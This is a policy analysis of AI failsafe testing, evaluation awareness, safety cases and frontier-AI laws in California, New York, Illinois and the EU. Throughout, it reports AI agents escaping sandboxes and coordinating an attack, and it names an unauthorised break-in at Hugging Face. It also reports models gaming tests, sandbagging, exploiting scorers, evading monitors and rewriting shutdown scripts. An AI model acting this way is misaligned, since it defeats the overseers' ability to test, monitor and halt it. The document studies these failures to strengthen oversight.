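OpenAI has since built a central halt system, *Control Room*, which stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, including training and evaluation, while public services have separate arrangements. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), describes the mechanism. Every job has an identifier and must send a request to the servers that run the model before it can produce more output. The servers check the job's permission and refuse the request if staff or the monitoring system have marked the job as stopped. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the servers keep a temporary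 copy of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse requests by default.

The design is sound because the check happens outside the model and the researchers' own programs, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build in a way to stop. But the 35 seconds start at the order to halt. On 20 September, nearly all the delay came before anyone had stopped anything, and after the 27 June alert, staff never gave an order to halt. A drill that starts with the order would have missed both problems.

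A better drill would begin with a harmless, planted violation that the staff on duty don't know about, and run until the last output stops. It would time each stage separately, so that a slow decision would show up even if the halt itself was fast. Testers should also repeat the drill with Control Room switched off, to check whether the refusal by default works. Even a 35-second delay can matter when many agents are running. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on one mathematical problem, and if each acted once every ten seconds, they would take another 35,000 actions before the halt took effect.

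### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a developer runs a test many times and the failsafe never fails. How low can the failure rate be said to be?

Let *p* be the chance that the failsafe fails in any one run. The chance of no failures in *n* independent runs is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get a bound with 95% confidence, find the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving gives

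*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the answer is about 3/*n* when *n* is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For 1,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) = 0.00299, or about 0.3%. A rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures in a million tasks. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. But if it were higher than 0.3%, fewer than one in 20 tests of 1,000 runs would show no failures.

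| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 220,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

All of this depends on the runs being independent, so no run can affect another. At the AI Security Institute, one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. OpenAI's agents used their unauthorised channel to share what they learned. If a thousand agents can communicate, their runs may count as one very large run.

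The runs must also cover the conditions in which people will use the failsafe. Suppose a developer's 1,000 runs consist of 10 scenarios repeated 100 times each. If the scenario entirely decides the outcome, the developer has only 10 independent observations, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 26%. Usually the scenario only partly decides the outcome, so the effective number of runs is between 10 and 1,000. Statisticians estimate it as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 runs count as about 92 independent runs, and the bound is 3.2%. OpenAI likewise says in its system card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

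The rule of three is less useful for testing containment than for testing how a model tends to behave, because it treats failure as random, with the same probability in every run. A gap in a network filter is present in every run but does no harm until an agent finds it. After that, the filter may fail every time against any agent that knows about the gap.

### Setting a legal pass mark

A law on failsafe testing has to set a maximum failure rate and a confidence level, which together determine how many test runs a developer needs. For example, to show with 95% confidence that a failsafe fails less than 1% of the time, a developer needs 299 runs without a failure. A law that required only "no failures in testing" would reward developers for testing less, since 12 clean runs would satisfy it.

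The 299-run test would reject a good failsafe, one that fails only once in 1,000 uses, about a quarter of the time. A rule that allowed one failure in 473 runs would give the public the same assurance and would pass that failsafe about 92% of the time. Allowing one failure is better policy here, though legislators may find it awkward to write into law, provided the failure is not one of those that end the test on their own.

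Repeated testing is a more serious loophole. A failsafe that fails 1% of the time has a 1 in 20 chance of passing the 299-run test by luck. A developer who could repeat the test without changing the failsafe would probably pass within 14 attempts. The law would have to make developers register each test before running it and report every result.

No practical number of test runs can show that the worst outcomes are rare enough. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. If each run cost $50, as the fastest attempt on Zero Energy did, testing a single version of the model would cost $150 million. Regulators therefore need evidence other than a count of such runs, and in other dangerous industries they get it from an argument about how the system works.

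### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The aviation and nuclear power industries use them. The argument starts with a claim, such as "training this model on this cluster will not harm outsiders", and divides it into smaller claims that people can check. In this example, the smaller claims are that the model cannot reach the internet, that monitors will raise an alert within a stated time if it does, and that after an alert its output will stop before it can do serious damage. Tests of the kinds described above, or an analysis of the design, support each smaller claim.

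Using independent layers of protection makes it possible to argue that a system will very rarely fail. If two barriers each fail once in 100 attempts and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000 attempts, and a few hundred tests of each can support that figure. If one mistake can open both, the combined failure rate may be no better than one in 100. Much of the work in a safety case therefore goes into showing that the layers are independent. OpenAI chose two independent layers for its repair in September, which fits this reasoning.

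OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, says that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft, because models develop new behaviour at each level of capability.

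According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, the company now requires a safety review of both a model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to internal deployment, and again before external deployment. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or withhold the model.

During research, isolation matters most, because OpenAI doesn't believe that alignment alone can yet prevent harm. In October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company's frontier models have no live internet access during training. The move to internal deployment is the riskiest step, because employees then use a model that can access the internet, the company's messages and its source code. Isolation offers little protection at that point, so OpenAI relies on the model's alignment, filters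 and monitoring. For Astra, it added alignment tests that the model had to pass before staff could use it, followed by a period of restricted use. OpenAI also has outsiders test its most capable models before public release.

The evidence for such a review is weakest for the newest models. In August OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. That approach relies on behaviour at small scale predicting behaviour at large scale. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI had let some staff use a model built for very long tasks, and it misbehaved in ways that the tests before deployment had not caught. The company withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, and restored limited access once it had added monitoring. A law requiring safety cases would need to make developers respond in the same way, by reopening the case and suspending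 the use it covers whenever experience contradicts one of its claims.

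## Why a passed test may not be enough

A regulator uses a test result to judge how a model will behave once people rely on it. A clean result can mislead if the model recognised the test, or if the testers didn't bring out everything it could do. Even an accurate result may not hold for the model in use if the company removes a filter, adds tools, trains the model further or runs thousands of copies together.

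### How often models recognise a test

Researchers measure evaluation awareness either by asking a model to tell tests from real use or by counting how often it mentions a test unprompted. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project of LASR Labs and the UK's AI Security Institute, used the first method. In it, 12 models classified 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The AUROC score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

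When asked to spot tests, the models scored from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on how well the models spot tests unprompted, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. That assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

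A model may recognise a test without saying so, so unprompted mentions give only a lower limit on awareness. In June 2026 Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, gave models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI a well-known Anthropic test, in which a fictional scenario threatens the model's goals or its continued operation. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. Neo Research attributes the rise to the models becoming more capable in general. The table also includes a figure for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 from Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum post that draws on Anthropic's published reports, and the o3 figures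 come from OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026).

| Model | Test | How often the model recognised it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Apollo Research's tests for scheming | Up to a third of runs | Li and colleagues |
| OpenAI o3 | Alignment tests, before and after one stage of training | 2%, then 20.6% | OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's behavioural audits | 10–15%, against 1–3% for earlier models | *Where we are on evaluation awareness* |
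| Kimi K2.6 | Anthropic's scenario test, run by Neo Research | 60% | Constantin |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The same | Nearly 80% | Chow |

These rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. Even for a single model, the rate depends on the test. Li and colleagues cite another Anthropic measurement in which Sonnet 4.5's rate climbed from 20% to 80% during training. o3's rate rose during training that was meant to improve its abilities and included no alignment tests, so a developer can produce evaluation awareness without trying to.

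A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. According to the forum post, Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos and found that it recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour with no trace in its written reasoning. According to the same post, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests so often that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

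### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test does not distort the result if it behaves as it normally would. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test.

Newer models may respond more strongly to being told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (November 2026) gave models a test that offered a tempting shortcut, with and without a line telling them it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The added line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but its predecessor's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated far less than other models on most of peralice's tests, but it exploited a flawed scorer in an ordinary programming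 task. The work took a couple of days and the comparison covers one environment, so it is only suggestive. If the result holds up, Fable 5.2's low scores partly reflect how easily it recognises that kind of test.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied responded worse to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests than in similar real work. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of what the evaluation measured moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real work was largest for the models that most often guessed the evaluation's aim wrongly. The effect of knowing the aim may also explain peralice's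 result, since the added line revealed part of it.

### More realistic tests

The obvious remedy is a test that looks like ordinary work. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes one way to build such a test from real conversations with a recent model. Testers remove identifying details, keep the opening of each conversation and let the new model continue. OpenAI's replay of Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra was similar.

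Such a replay still contains traces of the model that took part in the original conversation. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the final messages in real conversations and found that the original model's style still affected how much the record seemed like a test. The researcher Igor Ivanov reports having built alignment tests that models could not distinguish from real use, but his account is brief and describes his own method.

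Replays are also limited to situations that users have already created. The AI Security Institute had to invent scenarios to tempt GPT-6 Astra into an attack, and invented scenarios are easier to recognise as tests. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't obtain the private conversations that replays require, so the most realistic evidence stays with the company being examined. However, OpenAI has agreed to let staff from the evaluation group Transluce spend six weeks reviewing its internal alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

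### Looking inside the model

A model processes text as long lists of numbers, and researchers can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to find patterns in them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied probes to six models and found that each model's internal signals separated test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. This shows that the models hold some information about the difference. But the probes are too weak to establish that a model did not recognize a test in a particular run. At an AUROC of 0.7, a probe comparing a test prompt with a real one would still rank them in the wrong order three times in ten.

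Researchers can also suppress such a signal and see whether behaviour changes. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. When Anthropic suppressed one signal associated with testing, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved moderately more often. It then misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 normally does, but less often than Sonnet 4.5. The ordinary test had therefore made the model look somewhat better than it was. Suppressing other signals had much smaller effects, so researchers could miss the problem if they chose the wrong one.

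*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a harder check of this method by Hua and colleagues (2025). They trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then altered its internal signals until it behaved in the test as it did with real users. They could confirm that this worked because they had planted the behaviour themselves. Nobody has that knowledge of a commercial model, so a small change in behaviour after suppression could mean either that the model is sound or that the suppression didn't work.

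### Ability that testers miss

Testers can underestimate a model's abilities even when it is hiding nothing, a problem called *under-elicitation*. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. Ten attempts will all fail about 82% of the time, while an attacker who makes 500 will almost certainly succeed at least once. Results also depend on the instructions the model is given. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen to suit one model family could understate another family's ability to recognise tests by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst of the 12 models they tested.

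A refusal can also look like inability. In an outside assessment that DeepSeek commissioned of one of its models, the evaluators searched the logs of their capability tests for refusals that might have distorted the scores (Concordia AI, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, 2026). Deliberate underperformance is harder to find. When OpenAI gave o3 a reason to do badly on a test, the model underperformed in 1.7% of samples late in its capability training and in 10.8% of samples from the release version, which had been through further training, including safety training.

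The usual way to look for abilities that a test missed is to use better tools, make more attempts, and give a test copy of the model extra training to draw them out. Each of these methods can show that a model is more capable than it seemed, but none can show that testers have found the limit of what it can do. A rule can at least require testers to report their tools, attempts and spending, so that a regulator can compare them with what a determined attacker would have.

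### When the tested model is not the one in use

In Concordia AI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases without additional guardrails and in 12% with them. DeepSeek publishes the model's weights, so anyone can download it and run it without the guardrails, and the 12% figure applies only to services that use them. Both figures are uncertain because the model often recognised this type of test. If regulators accepted only the result with guardrails, they would be judging an open-weight model by a version that many users don't have.

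Models also change after release. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, a paper from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives early examples. Researchers removed a model's safety training with a few harmful examples, for as little as $200, and developers found that added tools and supporting software could bring out dangerous abilities. A model that kept learning during use would have no finished version to test.

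Any scheme that issues certificates at a fixed date has a weakness, because a model can change after it is tested. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a scheme from CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, which invited companies to submit models for tests in June and July and planned to issue certificates afterwards. A certificate from these tests would be good evidence about the summer version of a model but poor evidence about an autumn update.

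Repeat testing is the natural answer, and some evidence suggests it helps if the tests are updated with what is learned from real use. OpenAI found that when it improved a model's results on tests built from real incidents, the model also behaved more safely in use. It also found that tests need to match the length of real tasks. Repeating every test after every small update would be impractical, so a rule would need to require a short set of tests for routine changes and the full set whenever the model gains new tools, wider permissions or noticeably greater ability.

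A test can also miss a flaw because it uses too few agents. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a gap in its sandbox. A test with 100 separate agents has about a 1% chance of revealing the gap, but among 30,000 agents the chance that at least one finds it is 95%. If the agents can exchange messages, the others can then use the gap too, much as hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack in July after sharing what they knew. Testers would have to run agents together, in realistic numbers and with the same means of communication as in deployment. OpenAI's containment tests already use groups of models, but they focus more on whether the barriers hold than on how bad conduct spreads within a group.

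Monitoring in use avoids most of these problems because it observes the real model doing real work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. But monitoring starts only when the model can already do harm, and a developer can't monitor copies that other people have downloaded.

### The comparison with vehicle emissions

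In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected laboratory tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions with portable instruments while driving the cars, and the European Union later added road tests to its approval procedure.

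The study is useful here because the researchers measured the same thing in both settings. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison of tests with real work is the closest equivalent for AI, and OpenAI has begun to track the gap between the two. A regulator could ask for the size of that gap with every propensity test.

The comparison with Volkswagen is weaker on blame. Its engineers wrote the software on purpose, so the law could forbid it and investigators could find it in the code. Nobody writes evaluation awareness into a model, and a developer may not know how much it affects the results. It is also less certain whether testing makes a model look better or worse, because the cars were always cleaner in the laboratory, while OpenAI's models did worse in its tests.

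Testing under real conditions is also much easier for cars than for AI models. A car pollutes continuously, so an hour's drive is informative, and the drive is harmless. A model might commit a serious violation only once in many thousands of tasks, and giving it a real opportunity to attack someone would create the danger the test is meant to prevent.

Surprise inspections are better suited to catching cheating by a company, as in the Volkswagen case, than cheating by an AI model. An unannounced test would make it harder for a company to prepare a special version or switch on extra safeguards for the day. It would do little about a model that recognises the test from its content, since such a model doesn't need advance notice. The case for surprise tests of AI so far rests mostly on this reasoning, not on trials.

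### What a rule may infer from a pass or a fail

If a model fails a capability test, that is nearly conclusive evidence that it has the capability, even if it passes a later run. Failing a propensity test proves that the model will do what the test checks for in some circumstances, but it may do so less often in ordinary use. A regulator could reasonably restrict the model after such a failure and let the developer use evidence from comparable real work to argue that the test exaggerated the risk.

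A pass shows only that this version of the model, with these safeguards, tools and number of agents, did not fail under the tested conditions. The number of runs limits how low a failure rate the test can establish. A pass can justify allowing the model to be used under the same conditions with monitoring, but that permission should lapse when the conditions change.

A rule also needs a third result, "inconclusive", for cases like Apollo's. Li and colleagues recommend that testers publish how recognisable each test is alongside its results. If the model recognised most of the test, the regulator should record the result as inconclusive and treat the model as not yet having passed. Otherwise, the models best at spotting tests would be the most easily approved.

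## Laws that require a safety plan

Lawmakers have so far let AI developers make most decisions about tests and pass marks. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require each large developer to write and follow a plan for managing severe risks, called a *safety framework*. More governments have enacted this requirement than any other for frontier models, and California and the EU can already enforce it.

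### How a plan becomes binding

The law lists the subjects the plan must cover, and the developer decides what to promise on each. A typical plan names the dangerous abilities the developer will test for, the results it would consider too dangerous and the safeguards it would then add. The developer publishes the plan or a summary of it, and reports on its assessments when it releases a model. If it doesn't follow the plan, the state can seek a penalty.

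Suppose a company promises in its safety plan to install a second monitor before releasing any model that evades its monitors in more than 1% of test runs. No official chose or approved the 1% limit, but the company breaks the law if it skips the second monitor and releases a model that evades the monitors in 3% of runs. A competitor whose plan sets the limit at 5% could lawfully release the same model without one.

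### Why legislators chose plans over technical rules

California first tried a stricter bill, SB 1047 (2024), which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Critics said this was technically infeasible and would hinder open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a group of experts, who set out a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). SB 53 followed a few months later. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature describes it as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

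New York's legislature also began with a stricter bill. The version it passed in June 2025 would have banned the deployment of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. In response to the governors' objections, legislators in both states dropped a rule about the model itself but kept the duty to have a plan.

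Supporters of this approach also argue that detailed rules would soon become outdated. The American Enterprise Institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that develops faster than legislators can regulate it in detail. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by requiring companies, which have most of the expertise, to produce evidence that lawmakers can use when writing later laws.

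The argument is convincing for test thresholds, since a benchmark can become useless within months, but it is weaker for basic precautions. A rule requiring developers to keep their monitors running whenever they test a dangerous model without its usual safeguards would still have made sense in July 2026, when OpenAI had such monitors but didn't use them.

Requiring safety frameworks was also practical because it added little to what the largest developers were already doing voluntarily. In the act's findings, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledges that these developers had published frameworks but adds that some developers' reports were neither consistent nor sufficient to protect the public.

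### California

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards applied in response, the security of unreleased models, the use of outside assessors and internal governance.

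The framework covers only *catastrophic risk*. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only three kinds of contribution count: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and evading the control of the model's developer or user. This definition also applies to the risks from internal use that the framework must cover.

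A developer therefore has to address loss of control only where it could lead to a disaster. Nothing reported about the break-in at Hugging Face suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion. A company could comply with the act even if its plan ignored escapes as small as this one, although small escapes are probably its best evidence of how likely a large one is.

The word "approaches" also allows developers to promise very little. For example, the act requires them to describe how they use third parties to assess risk. OpenAI addresses this requirement in its *Frontier Governance Framework* by writing that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which doesn't commit the company to asking anyone.

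In its transparency report on a new model, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A *system card*, the long technical document that companies usually publish with a new model, can serve as this report. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of material removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

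The act also forbids the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The Attorney General enforces the act, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law and defines catastrophic risk in the same way. Unlike California's law, it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, so a plan that only sketches an approach could satisfy California's law but not New York's.

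New York also has a regulator with more power to raise the standard. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the RAISE Act. The office could probably specify how much detail is enough without another statute. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

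Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the requirement to have a framework starts a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

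The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state's Senate, uses California's thresholds and repeats California's ten subjects almost word for word. It adds an annual independent audit and requires companies to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which would help outsiders compare models. The penalties match New York's, and only the Attorney General can seek them. The act lists a developer's failure to follow its own framework as a violation.

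Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice, because developers will operate in all three states. Levi and colleagues instead see an emerging patchwork. "National standard" is the more accurate description for the frameworks themselves, since a company can write one plan detailed enough for New York and use it everywhere.

The federal government may try to block these laws. In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The department could argue that a duty to publish a safety plan is compelled speech, which the US Constitution restricts. A law that requires disclosure is more vulnerable to that argument than one that requires only a safeguard.

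### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it with adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents. The safety and security chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice explains how to do this in more detail than the Act. Providers that sign the Code can rely on it to show that they comply until the EU adopts harmonised standards, while those that don't sign have to show it in some other way.

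Signatories write a framework and send it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must assess loss of control as one of four named risks, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, they define tiers of increasing danger and decide in advance how much risk they would accept. The public may see only a summary.

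The Code also requires a company to decide who is responsible for these risks. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published by DG CNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, identifies four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the system works. The framework must describe who has each one, and those people must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. This matters in practice because in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's staff saw several warnings and nobody stopped the agents.

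OpenAI's public summary assigns oversight of systemic risk in Europe to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited and refers readers to another document for more on governance. The full version that the AI Office receives may contain more detail.

| Law | What the plan must cover on loss of control | What the public sees | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risk from a model that evades control, including during internal use | Framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | Signed 29 September 2025; in force 1 January 2026 |
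| New York, RAISE Act | The same, "in detail" | The same | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Signed 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026; in force 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | The same as California | The same as California, plus audit findings | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Signed 6 July 2026; in force 1 January 2027; frameworks from 1 January 2028 |
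| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Risk tiers, and the level of risk the company will accept | Often only a summary | European Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

European penalties can be much larger than California's. For a company with $2 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be about $60 million in Europe, while a single violation in California would cost at most $1 million. The Commission can also take a model off the European market, which none of the state laws allows.

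### The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI

The best-known dispute under SB 53 concerns loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, in which it defined three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but none for harmful manipulation, the fourth risk in the European Code. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them.

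The tiers for loss of control describe what a model can do:

| Tier | General ability | Ability to deceive or evade monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks, but below the level of an expert | Deceives only in narrow situations with heavy prompting |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably evades several methods of detection, including monitors that read its reasoning |
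| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion |

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said that its older Preparedness Framework is still the basis for how it manages severe risks, and that the newer framework explains how its practices fit particular regulations. It had assessed the new models under the older framework. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework has no category for loss of control.

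OpenAI's own wording gives it some support. The company wrote that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that most of its work on loss-of-control tiers is "exploratory". It didn't explicitly promise to publish a tier for each model. It also published a long section on alignment in Astra's system card, and SB 53 lets a system card serve as the transparency report.

The Midas Project has the stronger argument on whether OpenAI owed the public some result. OpenAI also wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that it reviews the tiers for every risk before deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. SB 53 requires a developer to summarise the assessments it makes under its framework and their results. If OpenAI reviewed the loss-of-control tiers for Astra, it should have summarised its findings. If it skipped the review,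 it needs to explain how that was consistent with the framework. The alignment section may be an adequate summary, but a court might reasonably expect it to address the scale OpenAI chose.

It isn't obvious which tier Astra belongs in. The model sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when told to, which goes beyond most of what the company describes in tier 1, but tier 2 requires a model to evade detection "reliably". A published assessment would let outsiders examine this kind of judgement.

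Publishing a tier might still have changed little. Nolan and Forlini report that OpenAI committed to different safeguards for each tier, but the framework's section on safeguards doesn't link any particular measure to a tier. In that section, OpenAI promises to tailor its measures to a model's abilities and to hold back a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. If OpenAI had placed Astra in tier 2, nobody could have told from the framework what the company then had to do.

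The complaint also shows that California's Attorney General may be able to enforce a commitment OpenAI made to satisfy the European Code. The tiers exist because the Code calls for them, but OpenAI used one document for both Europe and California, and SB 53 requires a company to comply with its own framework.

An earlier complaint was also about wording. In February the Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI answered that a model with high cyber risk needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI admitted that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model, which meant that it interpreted the rule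 at the same time as it applied it.

OpenAI's framework is even vaguer about unreleased models. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", but doesn't specify which cases. Its security measures include running models in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections. OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes in July, but they got out. A company can keep a promise to have a control even if the control doesn't work, so a plan is much more useful if it also states how well each control must perform.

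### The Commission's first requests

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. More than 30 providers received them, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. One set of questions covered safety and security, and another covered copyright and transparency. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their Article 55 duties, Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

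The first round of information requests went mainly to companies that weren't already in informal contact with the AI Office, and the Commission wouldn't say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. By October it had sent requests to both. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. The office asked about the break-in at Hugging Face and about an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

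*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for further details. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions test both whether a company followed its plan and whether the plan works. SB 53 does not give California officials a similar power to demand answers.

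If the answers are unsatisfactory, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint someone to do so, and it can require the company to give access. Before ordering changes, it normally holds a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. It can order the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine companies for breaching their duties, giving misleading or incomplete answers, or refusing access.

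On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen thinks a recall is unlikely. By late November, the known enforcement still consisted of requests for information, and an open letter from several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers urged EU leaders to use the remaining powers.

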